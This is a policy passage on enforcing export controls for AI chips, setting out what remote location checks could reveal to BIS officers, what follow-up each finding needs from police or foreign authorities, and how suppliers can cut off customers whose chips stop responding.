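Remote checks would let BIS's few officers skip most of the chips that respond normally and focus on those that don't. Someone with physical access or legal powers would still have to follow up on several findings.

| Finding | What a remote check offers | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A running chip is near its approved site | Strong evidence | Usually nothing |
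| A silent chip is broken, in storage or gone | A reason to ask | A visit |
| A Chinese company secretly controls the buyer | Clues in public records | Local authorities who can demand bank and company records |
| Someone lied to the seller | A mismatch between the paperwork and the replies | Local police and prosecutors |
| A smuggled chip is in a Chinese data centre | At best, a rough location | Cooperation from Beijing, which is unlikely |

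A failed location check doesn't recover the chips, so police also have to seize them. The result could help police get a search warrant while the servers are in Malaysia or Singapore. Penalties would come under the same export control law as in the Supermicro case, and people abroad would be just as hard to reach.

A supplier can act sooner than any of these authorities because it doesn't need to prove a crime before it stops selling to a customer whose chips no longer respond to location checks. It can also withhold repairs and software support. This could badly hurt an honest customer with a faulty network, so suppliers should offer a quick inspection first. All sellers must also refuse the customer, or it can keep buying chips elsewhere. Megaspeed reportedly kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off.
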